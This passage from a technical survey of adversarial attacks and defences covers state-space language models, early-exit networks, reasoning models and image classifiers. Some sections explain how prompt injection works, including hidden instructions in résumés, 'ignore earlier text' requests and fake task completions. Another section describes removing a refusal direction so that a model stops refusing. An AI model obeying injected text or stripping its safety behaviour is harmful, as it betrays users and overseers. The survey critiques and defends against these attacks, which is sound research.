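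Ending the prompt with a reminder to use the first abstract raised Mamba's average score under attack from 0.091 to 0.165. It also raised the average score to 0.275 when there was no trigger.

Le Mercier and colleagues then looked for signs of damage inside Mamba's 64 blocks. They report a correlation of −0.97 between the retrieval score and the size of block 29's output just after the trigger. This figure seems to depend on a scoring error that they correct elsewhere in the paper. Under one trigger, the software cut the first letter off each answer, so "True" became "rue" and was marked wrong. For prompts with the reminder, the paper's values for the seven triggers and the unattacked prompt give a correlation of −0.97 if that trigger scores zero, but about −0.1 with its corrected score. This trigger enlarged the block's output more than any other but did no significant damage.

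Block 29 may still matter, because a search for triggers that enlarged its output found one that lowered Mamba's score to 0.117. Only one of the seven English triggers lowered the score further. But a large output from this block is not a reliable sign that the model has forgotten something.

The successor architecture, Mamba-2, uses a single shrinking factor for all the numbers in each of its heads, so an attacker has to produce strong shrinkage in many heads at once. The seven triggers had mixed effects on a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model, and three raised its score. Le Mercier and colleagues then had another language model propose new triggers and learn from the results. Of the 95 they tested, 37 reduced the score to zero. The starting score was only 0.117, or about 56% accuracy, so this too was a small loss in absolute terms.

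### Adding attention back

Many developers now combine the two designs. In Jamba, one layer in eight uses attention and the rest are Mamba layers. That was enough for the model to resist all seven English triggers, probably because the attention layers store information about each token as the model reads it. A later trigger can overwrite the Mamba layers' memory but cannot change what the attention layers have already stored.

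Nemotron-3-Nano, a hybrid of 23 Mamba-2 layers, six attention layers and expert layers, was also mostly resistant. Six of the seven triggers left its score at or above its normal level of 0.892. The seventh lowered it to 0.683, a loss of about ten points of accuracy, so a hybrid can still be vulnerable.

One trigger, found by an automated search, reduced Jamba's score from nearly perfect to zero. The trigger is a string containing a special token that marks the end of a text. It did the same to Mamba and to Pythia, which has no recurrent memory to overwrite, but Nemotron and three instruction-tuned transformers resisted it. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the string probably exploits several weaknesses, including the meaning of the special token. Jamba's failure is therefore poor evidence that its Mamba layers make it vulnerable.

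### Do hybrids make prompt injection worse?

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document so that a model reading it performs a different task from the one its user requested. A job applicant might hide instructions in a résumé. Le Mercier and colleagues suggest that a trigger could help the attack by first erasing the user's request from the model's memory, and that this makes hybrids more vulnerable than transformers. They tested Jamba and two Llama transformers on three datasets. The table shows how often the injected task succeeded, from 0 to 1.

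| Text before the injected task | Jamba | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape characters | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| A request to ignore earlier text | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| A fake completion of the first task | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All three combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The combined attack multiplied Jamba's figure by 1.52 and the smaller Llama's by 1.27, but reduced the larger Llama's to 0.61 of its starting value. Le Mercier and colleagues take this as evidence that damage to the hidden state makes injection more effective.

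The results for the individual attacks do not support that conclusion well. The larger Llama's fall comes from the request to ignore earlier text, which lowered the attack's success rate when used alone, as Le Mercier and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The fake completion is closer to the triggers that damaged Mamba most. It multiplied the success rate by 1.46 for both Jamba and the larger Llama, which has no Mamba layers. Jamba's rate rose by 22 points, compared with 13 for the larger Llama. But the smaller Llama's rate fell by 2 points, so the effect differs by about 15 points even between two transformers.

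Jamba was also the easiest of the three models to attack without any added text, and the models differ in size and training as well as architecture. A better test would compare models that differ only in their share of attention layers. Until someone runs that test, the evidence shows that Jamba is vulnerable to prompt injection, but not that its Mamba layers make it more vulnerable.

### Detectors that read the model's internals

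If triggers leave traces inside a model, a detector might find them before the text reaches the model that acts on it. *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026) passes each document through a separate copy of Mamba and summarises Mamba's internal activity at each token in 409 numbers. A classifier made of decision trees then labels each token as harmless or malicious. Because the detector runs separately, it can protect any kind of language model.

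They tested the detector on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: the original, one with malicious phrases, and one with harmless phrases in the same places. They report F1, which combines the share of malicious documents the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Using the 200 most useful of the 409 numbers, the detector had an F1 of 99.3% when it had seen the same triggers in other résumés during training. When they held out groups of similar triggers from training, F1 averaged 91.6% and was 82.2% in the worst of the three groups.

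In that worst case, the detector caught 83% of malicious résumés and wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless ones. A third of the test documents were malicious. If only one résumé in 100 were malicious, more than 90% of the alarms would be false. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review every alarm, partly because the detector tends to misclassify semicolons and the word "I", which are more common in some people's writing than in others'.

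It is also unclear whether CLASP detects memory loss or just suspicious wording. It was trained on only 15 malicious phrases, and some closely resemble the two triggers that did not significantly harm Mamba in the retrieval test. Le Mercier and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the detector, but they note that such an attacker could use its output to refine a trigger until CLASP no longer flags it.

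*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) tested a detector against adaptive attackers. The detector tracks what fraction of the slowest-fading number in the model's memory remains after each step, on the reasoning that no attack can erase the memory without lowering that fraction. When it monitored all 24 layers of a small Mamba model, its F1 score was 96.1%, which fell to 84.2% when the attacker imitated the internal statistics of harmless text. A version that monitored only one layer fell from 61.9% to 37.0% against a simpler adaptive attack. Half of the test prompts were malicious, so flagging every prompt would have scored 66.7%, more than the single-layer version scored even without an adaptive attacker. On a hybrid model called Zamba2, F1 was 89.1%.

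These results need independent confirmation. The malicious prompts in the main tests were sentences with their words shuffled, so the detector may have learned to recognise scrambled text rather than attacks. In the single-layer test, the average shrinking factor was almost the same for these prompts (0.9090) as for ordinary sentences (0.9086). Bonetto reports that the model, which has only 130 million parameters, normally solves 61% of a set of school mathematics problems and 48% of a set of programming tasks. Models this small usually solve very few of either, which casts doubt on the large losses reported under attack.

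### Adversarial training of state space models

Instead of planting a phrase, an attacker can slightly change every part of an input. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) studied this attack on small image classifiers that read a CIFAR-10 image one pixel at a time, as a sequence of 1,024 steps. A small error at one pixel enters the model's memory and carries over to later steps, so errors can accumulate.

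If the parameters of the memory update are the same for every input, the average error in the output has a proven lower limit that depends on those parameters and grows with the length of the sequence. Parameters that depend on the input, as in Mamba, can avoid this lower limit, but the theoretical upper limit on the error can then become almost infinite.

The table shows accuracy on attacked images, with perturbations of up to about 8/255. S4 and DSS are older state space designs with fixed factors, and Mega combines a similar design with attention. The last row is DSS with a small added module that rescales each output by an amount that depends on that output.

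| Model | 10-step PGD, after PGD training | AutoAttack, after PGD training | AutoAttack, after TRADES training |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 36.2% | 30.9% | 30.6% |
| DSS | 37.3% | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| Mamba | 36.0% | 33.1% | 29.9% |
| Mega | 40.5% | 25.8% | 37.5% |
| DSS with rescaling | 40.7% | 28.5% | 37.6% |

Models with attention did best under PGD, but AutoAttack reversed the order when the models had been trained against PGD. With TRADES, a training method that balances ordinary and robust accuracy, attention kept its advantage under AutoAttack. The benefit of adding attention therefore depends on the training method, which a test using only PGD would not have shown. Input-dependent factors gave no consistent benefit either. Mamba, which uses them, did better than S4 and DSS after one kind of training and worse after the other.

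Qi and colleagues suggest that attention helps mainly by rescaling the errors that come out of the memory. The last row supports this, because the simple module reproduces both attention's gain after TRADES and its weakness after PGD training. Two other versions of the module improved AutoAttack accuracy after both kinds of training. The module also avoids the overfitting seen with attention. As PGD training continued, Mega's accuracy under PGD on new images fell from 40.5% to 30.7%, even though it kept improving on the training images.

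An attacker who can add to the training data may not need to alter inputs later. *The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a simplified setting where a state space model would normally learn the right rule, adding certain training examples makes it fail on new data. These examples are correctly labeled, so checking labels would not reveal the attack.

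### Safety training in other designs

Replacing attention leaves some of the transformer's weaknesses in place. In many language models, a single direction in the internal representation largely controls whether the model refuses a request, and someone with the weights can make the model comply by removing that direction. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that transformers, Mamba models, the recurrent RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2 share this representation. A direction found in a transformer could be translated into a Mamba model, where removing it also stopped the model from refusing. The effect was weaker in RWKV-6 and in Zamba2's attention layers. Tools that monitor this direction may also work across architectures.

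Most language models write from left to right, but diffusion language models start with a blank answer and fill in many positions at once over a series of steps. Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) found in *DiffuGuard* that safety methods designed for left-to-right writing do not fully carry over to diffusion models. The models they studied usually refused openly harmful requests, but disguised ones could produce signs of both refusal and compliance at different positions in the same step. The usual procedure keeps the words the model is most confident in, which can discard the signs of refusal, and words fixed early strongly influence the rest of the answer. Their defence adds randomness to the early choices, then checks each block of text and rewrites it if it seems unsafe. Across four models and six kinds of attack, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 47.9% to 14.7%.

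## Early exits and computation that adapts to the input

An ordinary image classifier does the same calculations for every image of a given size, so an attacker can change its answer but hardly affect how long it takes. Some designs do less computation on easy inputs, which lets an attacker alter those inputs so that they require more. Varying the amount of computation can also help defenders. Hardened networks with several exits need less computation, and language models that reason for longer resist some attacks better.

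### How early exits save computation

*BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) added early exits, which are small classifiers placed partway through standard image networks. Each exit computes a probability for each class. If the prediction is confident enough, the network returns it and stops. Otherwise the image continues to the next exit, and if it reaches the last one, the network returns that prediction regardless of confidence.

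BranchyNet measures confidence by entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each class. With ten classes, an answer that gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.08. An even split between two classes has 0.69, and an even split among all ten has 2.30. If the threshold is 0.3, only the first of these answers lets the image leave.

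Suppose a network has three exits, which an image reaches after 20%, 50% and 100% of the full computation. In a three-exit version of AlexNet, 65.6% of CIFAR-10 images left at the first exit, 25.2% at the second and 9.2% at the last. With those shares, the average cost is

0.656 × 20% + 0.252 × 50% + 0.092 × 100% ≈ 35%

of the full computation. An attacker who pushes every image to the last exit raises this to 100%, or about 2.9 times as much. In a three-exit ResNet the shares were 41.5%, 13.8% and 44.7%, which gives an average cost of 60%, so the same attack would multiply it by only 1.7. The more a network saves, the more an attacker can take away. The exit positions here are invented, and on an ordinary processor Teerapittayanon and colleagues measured speed-ups of 1.5 times for AlexNet and 1.9 for ResNet.

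An attacker has little to gain from a network without early exits. Some chips skip multiplications by zero, so processing an image that produces fewer zeros can take more energy even in a fixed network. But *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), cites a study that found energy use rose by at most about 3% for image classifiers.

### Slowdown attacks

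*A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic study of slowdown attacks on multi-exit networks. An earlier attack, ILFO, targeted networks that skip some of their layers. Hong and colleagues tested versions of VGG-16 and MobileNet with 14 exits each, a ResNet-56 with 27, and a six-exit MSDNet, which was designed for early exits.

To measure how much computation was saved, they plotted the share of images that had exited against the share of the full computation used, and took the area under the curve. This area, the "efficacy", is close to 1 if nearly all images exit very early and 0 if none do.

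Ordinary attacks did not reliably slow the networks down. A version of PGD that raised the average loss over all exits cut VGG-16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89% to 10%, but the network's early-exit efficacy rose from 0.77 to 0.85. Its wrong predictions had high confidence, so it stopped at even earlier exits.

The slowdown attack instead pushes the output of every early exit towards equal probabilities for all classes, which gives the lowest confidence and the highest entropy. It takes the same small steps as PGD and changes each pixel by at most 0.03, just under 8/255.

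| Network | Efficacy on CIFAR-10 | Efficacy on Tiny ImageNet | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | 0.89 → 0.06 | 0.64 → 0.06 | 85% → 17% |
| VGG-16 | 0.77 → 0.01 | 0.39 → 0.00 | 88% → 13% |
| MobileNet | 0.83 → 0.01 | 0.42 → 0.02 | 87% → 12% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.52 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.00 | 87% → 19% |

The attacker can avoid the loss of accuracy, which is a side effect. A variant of the attack that favoured the correct class left VGG-16 with 81% accuracy and an efficacy of 0.02. The user would then see mostly correct answers while the network's owner paid for the extra computation.

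Finding a separate change for each image takes more computation than the attack makes the model waste, so Hong and colleagues looked for methods that need less. A single change that could be added to any image lowered efficacy on CIFAR-10 only from 0.77 to 0.62 for VGG-16 and from 0.89 to 0.85 for MSDNet.

A more practical target is a network split between a small device and the cloud. The device runs the part up to the first exit and sends an image to the cloud only if the prediction there has low confidence. The round trip took about 11 milliseconds. MSDNet normally sent 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images, for average delays of 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds. Under attack it sent at least 96% of both, which raised the average delay to about 11 milliseconds, around 20 times the normal delay on CIFAR-10 but only 1.5 times on Tiny ImageNet. Gu, Gao and colleagues point out that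 the paper's headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times instead compares the added delay with the 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image.

Transfer attacks removed only part of the savings. Images built on MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, but images built on VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet. Images built on a surrogate trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, also lowered VGG-16's efficacy to 0.63. The attack cut SkipNet's computational savings from about 50% to 32%, although SkipNet skips layers and has no early exits.

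### Adversarial training with several exits

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label, but not to be confident at early exits. Hong and colleagues trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 in several ways. The last column shows accuracy under the version of PGD that attacks all exits together.

| Training | Efficacy, ordinary images | Efficacy, slowdown attack | Accuracy, slowdown attack | Accuracy, PGD on all exits |
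|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.01 | 13% | 10% |
| PGD | 0.61 | 0.33 | 70% | 23% |
| PGD on all exits | 0.53 | 0.32 | 70% | 35% |
| Slowdown images | 0.74 | 0.44 | 67% | 14% |

Training on PGD images protected the network's accuracy much better than it protected the computation saved by early exits. Early exits also saved less computation on ordinary images after this training, probably because adversarially trained networks are less confident in general. Training on slowdown images preserved more of the saved computation but lost most of the protection against PGD. Training on both kinds of image worked about as well as training on PGD images alone.

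Several exits can still be useful in a hardened network. In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained all the exits together on ordinary and attacked images. They attacked each exit separately, attacked the average of all exits, and used the single-exit attack that did the most damage across the whole network. The table shows the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks for hardened networks with one exit and with several.

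| Network and dataset | Ordinary accuracy, one / several exits | Robust accuracy, one / several exits | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 99.49% / 99.52% | 96.31% / 96.43% | 34.3% |
| ResNet-38, CIFAR-10 | 83.62% / 83.79% | 42.29% / 43.32% | 27.2% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 84.42% / 84.91% | 46.92% / 46.99% | 30.0% |

Robust accuracy rose by at most about one percentage point, so the main benefit was less computation. The exits also had to be hardened together, because an unhardened exit makes the network easy to fool. When Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-38 only against attacks on its last exit, an attack on the second exit reduced accuracy to 5.6%, compared with 42.3% for the network with a single exit.

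These results came from 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. The hardened ResNet-38 did about as well as its single-exit counterpart under a single gradient-sign step (51.05% against 51.11%) and under WRM, another gradient-based attack (83.77% against 83.35%). When the attack mixed the exits' losses at random, the network scored 44.9%. Hardening had already cut the computational savings from 63% to 27%, and none of these attacks was designed to delay the exit. When Hong and colleagues trained VGG-16 in a similar way, their slowdown attack lowered its efficacy from 0.57 to 0.32, so such an attack would probably shrink the savings in *Triple Wins*.

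*NEO-KD* (2023) describes a later form of adversarial training for multi-exit networks. It achieved higher accuracy under attack than methods adapted from single-exit networks.

### Delays that reach other users

When many devices share one cloud service, an attack on the exit decision can slow the service for everyone. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, attacked EdgeBoost, where a small network on the device answers if its top two class probabilities are far enough apart and otherwise sends the image to a larger network in the cloud. Changes of up to 8/255 per pixel raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, although the attacker made no extra requests.

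In their example, devices receive 50 images a second and the cloud can process about 36.5. Normally the devices send on 23 a second, or 63% of capacity. If an attacker controls 43% of the images and pushes them all to the cloud, the load reaches 95%. In a simple model of a queue, the average wait is

ρ / (μ(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of capacity in use and μ is the number of images the cloud can process per second. The wait therefore rises from about 47 milliseconds to 520, although the load has risen by only half. In a simulation with measured processing times, the delay that 99% of ordinary users' requests stayed within grew by a factor of 10.5. The factor depends heavily on how busy the service is and how unevenly requests arrive.

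One kind of countermeasure filters the image before it reaches the network. Gu, Gao and colleagues describe a filter based on JPEG compression that restored early exits for at least 85% of images under Hong and colleagues' attack. But *GateDrain* tested twelve simple filters, including JPEG compression, and adaptive attacks still sent at least 99.8% of images to the cloud with each one.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues propose limiting the cloud's work instead of trying to recognise attacks. Their system gives each user a budget, reserves some capacity for users who have proved their identity, and serves those users first. Anyone over the limit gets the answer their device has already computed. An attacker could evade individual budgets by creating many accounts, so an optional overall limit covers all unverified users. Once that limit is reached, legitimate unverified users also get the device's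 less accurate answers.

Variable running time can also leak information. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) shows that a cloud provider can use an answer's timing to infer which exit an image took, and from that learn a private property of the image. Choosing exits partly at random or adding dummy computation hides the timing, but both lose some of the speed gained from early exits.

### Language models that decide how long to reason

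Some language models also have early exits. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) describes altered text that slowed down three such designs. Text altered to slow one model also slowed others, and adversarial training didn't prevent this. Gu, Gao and colleagues cite another study in which a different form of training almost completely reversed one such slowdown but lowered ordinary accuracy by 8 to 18 points.

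Even a language model without early exits does a variable amount of work, because it writes one token at a time until it produces an end marker. In tests on three translation systems described in the survey, changing a single character or token increased processing time by 85% to 3,153%. Expert routing can also cause delays, because a repetitive prompt can overload a few experts while others sit idle.

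Reasoning models give an attacker more opportunity to increase computation because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, often out of the user's sight, and use more steps on problems that seem harder. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, hid unrelated puzzles in text that a model consulted to answer a question. On five sets of questions, OpenAI's o1 normally averaged 160 to 1,300 reasoning tokens, depending on the set. With the puzzles it averaged 7,150 to 7,710, while its accuracy changed by at most eight points in either direction. The puzzles added a roughly fixed amount of work, so the increase was largest, at 46-fold, on the questions that normally needed the least reasoning.

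Newer models have not become more resistant. On one set of questions, o3-mini and GPT-5 both normally used about 560 reasoning tokens, but under attack o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. Claude 3.7, from February 2025, used 1,710 tokens under attack, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, used 3,900. Kumar and colleagues also tested the attack on coding agents, which write and run software. Reasoning rose by up to 2.8 times in Claude Code, 4.3 times in Codex and 12.7 times in OpenCode, and the finished programs still passed all their tests.

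Three commercial and open detectors failed to flag the puzzles, which contain nothing harmful. Paraphrasing the text with another model first worked better. It removed the extra reasoning caused by general-purpose puzzles, but reasoning still rose by half when the puzzle was written to fit the surrounding text. Accuracy fell from 60% to between 40% and 50%. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of reasoning from the user's question alone, since the attacker controls only the other text.

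Gu, Gao and colleagues emphasise that only a hard limit on tokens guarantees a cap on computation. Instructing the model to be brief does not, because it may still produce a long output. A hard limit works without detecting the attack, but it can also cut off the reasoning on a difficult, legitimate question.

### Does longer reasoning make a model harder to fool?

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason, without adversarially training them for the tasks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite text from an attacker meant to make it answer 42. In another, it had to look up an answer on a web page containing hostile instructions. On tasks like these, which have a clear right answer, the attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned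 for longer.

More reasoning didn't reliably help when the rules were ambiguous. If a model must refuse to help with wrongdoing but may give general information, an attacker can look for wording that falls between the two. Zaremba and colleagues also tested an attack that tries to make the model think less, which would remove the protection.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found similar benefits in open models. They raised the reasoning limit from 100 tokens to 16,000 and prompted models that stopped early to continue. The share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Its prompt told it to ignore such instructions, so longer reasoning may mainly have helped it follow a clear rule. Refusals of harmful requests changed little.

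The benefit can reverse if the attacker can read the reasoning. If each token has a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one leak in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.0001, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Wu, Xiang and colleagues found that the share of reasoning free of injected content fell from about 90% to below 20% over the same range in one 14-billion-parameter model. This measure counts a failure even if the final answer is safe, so it matters most when the reasoning itself contains a secret. Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk if the model can use tools while it reasons, because a bad intermediate step may have an effect before the model gives its final answer.

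Extra reasoning mainly helps already robust models resist attacks on images, but *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that it also helped less robust models when the attack budget was small enough.

Limiting a model's reasoning can therefore make slowdown attacks less effective but make the model easier to fool. If QwQ-32B were capped at 100 reasoning tokens, a slowdown attack could barely lengthen its reasoning, but the model would follow about 65% of injected instructions instead of 25%.

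## Defences added as extra components

Designers also add components specifically to make a network harder to fool. A detector rejects suspicious inputs, a filter or purifier cleans them, randomness makes each run of the network different, and an ensemble combines several predictions. When researchers re-tested such defences, they found that many had made the gradient less useful to the attacker but left the network about as easy to fool as before. The main exception is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the predictions. It comes with a proof that small enough changes to the input cannot change the result.

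### A staircase in front of a classifier

Take a classifier with one input, a brightness x between 0 and 1. It answers "light" if x is at least 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, and its score is x − 0.5. A designer puts a staircase in front of it:

q(x) = (⌊10x⌋ + 0.5) / 10

The brackets mean rounding down. Every brightness from 0.5 up to 0.6 becomes 0.55, and every one from 0.4 up to 0.5 becomes 0.45. The rounding moves no input across 0.5, so the classifier gives the same answers as before.

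Suppose the brightness x is 0.58 and the attacker may change it by up to 0.1. A brightness of 0.49 is within that limit and is classified as "dark", so an adversarial example exists with or without the staircase. But the staircase is flat around 0.58, so the gradient of the score is zero there and PGD never changes x.

The attacker can use the real staircase in the forward pass but replace it with the straight line g(x) = x when computing the gradient. The slope is then 1, and steps of 0.03 move the input from 0.58 to 0.55, 0.52 and 0.49. The real staircase turns 0.49 into 0.45, which flips the model's answer. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. In their tests, using a smooth substitute in both passes worked far less well or not at all.

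An attacker can also measure the slope over a wider interval. The staircase rises from 0.45 at x = 0.48 to 0.65 at x = 0.68, a rise of 0.2 over a distance of 0.2, so the slope is again 1.

Thermometer encoding, a 2018 defence, used a staircase of this kind. It turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 became 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps with ramps in the gradient calculation and reduced the accuracy to 0%. Adding adversarial training had raised the reported accuracy to 80%, but the new attack cut it to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone. The network had trained against an attack that the staircase weakened, so it learned to resist only weak attacks.

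A component can mask gradients even if it contains no step functions. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024), a smooth convolutional front end with a skip connection strongly masked gradients.

### Nine defences, then thirteen

Thermometer encoding was one of nine ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues examined. Of the seven that relied on gradient masking, they broke six completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce their accuracy below the reported figures.

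Inventors then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen of the later defences they examined, even though the inventors of nearly all of them had tried some adaptive attack. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general.

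The table gives accuracy under attack for six of the defences in the two studies. The before and after figures in each row use the same attack budget, but the budget differs between rows.

| Added component | Dataset | Originally reported | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a generative purifier | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
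| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble with error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | CIFAR-10 | 48.4% | 0% |

K-winners-take-all is designed to destroy the gradient. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept and make the score jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. This estimates the slope over a wide interval, as in the staircase example, but in many dimensions.

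*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reported that combining weak defences gave little more protection than each gave alone, although ensembles seem promising because an attacker has to fool several networks at once. Adversarial examples also carried over between the defences. A later ensemble used error-correcting codes, with each network learning a different way to split the classes into two groups. Its apparent strength came largely from a numerically unstable chain of logarithms in its implementation. Removing that chain and using a more stable loss brought accuracy under attack below 20%, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong class lowered it further.

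The ensemble trained for diversity had no obvious masking. Its original evaluation used attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running the attack for 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack and adding a different kind brought accuracy to 0%.

Detectors can also fail when an attacker makes an adversarial image's class scores look ordinary. One of the thirteen defences added noise to each image and rejected it if the scores shifted too much, on the assumption that adversarial examples are unusually sensitive to noise. It reportedly caught 71.4% of attacks. PGD makes a network abnormally confident in the wrong answer, which makes the attack easier to detect. Tramèr and colleagues adjusted each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This reduced the detection rate to 17%, and to zero when they also averaged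 over the noise.

The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those the defences' inventors had tried. A complex defence often depends on only one or two of its parts, and an attacker who finds them can ignore the rest. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this work, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

### An ensemble modelled on the eye

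Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) drew on human vision for the defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. The eye constantly makes small involuntary movements, and its resolution falls towards the edge of the visual field, so the brain recognises an object from a stream of shifted and blurred views. They suggest that this helps make human vision hard to fool.

The network receives four versions of each CIFAR image, with 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, all scaled to the same size. Each version gets random noise, a random shift of up to three pixels, and small random changes in contrast and colour. The four colour images form a single input with 12 channels instead of three.

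The network also combines predictions from its own layers by vote. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on each layer of a ResNet-152 and found that an attack on the final prediction left the predictions from most earlier layers unaffected. For example, when an attack made the network label a dog as a car, the classifiers on the middle layers still labelled it a dog.

Their voting rule, CrossMax, limits the influence of any one layer. Suppose three layers score "dog" and "car" as (2, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 10), because an attack has fooled the third. A plain average gives 1.67 for "dog" and 3.67 for "car", so the fooled layer wins. CrossMax works in three steps:

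1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, which gives (0, −2), (0, −2) and (−10, 0).
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score across the layers. Both are already zero here, so nothing changes.
3. Take the middle score for each class, which is 0 for "dog" and −2 for "car".

"Dog" wins. For votes among layers, the actual system takes the third-highest score instead of the middle one, because early layers are less accurate.

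Combining three such networks, without adversarial training, gave 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. A little adversarial training raised these to 78.1% and 51.3%, compared with 73.7% and 42.7% for the best models on the leaderboard at the time. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so their random error is about four points.

Attacks on ordinary networks produce changes that look like noise, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that attacks on their network produced changes people could recognise as features of the wrong class. They proposed that a network with this property will usually be robust.

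Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking in the defence. The loss around an image was full of spikes, and it became much smoother once they fixed the defence's random choices. They also retrained the last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to measure the defence's robustness.

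They then built a stronger attack, mainly by replacing CrossMax with a plain average, creating adversarial examples on that version, and using them against the original. The table shows accuracy on 100 test images as they added each improvement to the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
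| Plus replacing CrossMax with an average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus averaging over the random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Plus more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Recognisable changes are therefore not good evidence of robustness. Some accuracy remains, whereas an ordinarily trained network would have almost none at this budget. Zhang and colleagues tested single networks trained with the public code, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released their larger ensembles or adversarially trained versions. They did not confirm or refute the 78.1% figure in this re-evaluation.

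A bug in the first version of the attackers' report allowed changes to images up to ten times larger than the budget. Fort found the bug, and the attackers now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

### Differential equations and diffusion models

Some defences pass numbers through a differential equation, which describes how they change continuously over time. SODEF, for example, aims to make slightly different inputs settle towards the same stable point. To save memory, its inventors computed gradients by the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards in time. The method is exact in theory, but solving the equations numerically introduces errors.

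Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared two ways of computing gradients to attack the SODEF defence on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.8% with the adjoint method and 49.3% with gradients computed directly through the defence. The same classifier without SODEF scored 53.7%, so SODEF reduced robustness by about four points, though it had seemed to add about four when attacked with the adjoint method.

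Diffusion models raise the same problem on a larger scale. These models learn to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), adds enough noise to an image to drown out an attacker's changes, but not so much that it erases the object. A diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result.

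Computing a gradient through this process takes a lot of memory because the gradient passes through many runs of a large network. Lee and Kim approximated it by using fewer denoising steps. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, recomputed the steps one at a time to get exact gradients and corrected errors in earlier programs that had tried to do the same. With each image purified only once, their corrections lowered an earlier estimate for DiffPure from 62.1% to 48.0%.

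The random noise causes further disagreement. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) let the attacker know in advance which noise a similar purifier would add. The table shows estimates for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. The classifiers differ, so small gaps between the estimates mean little.

| Test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
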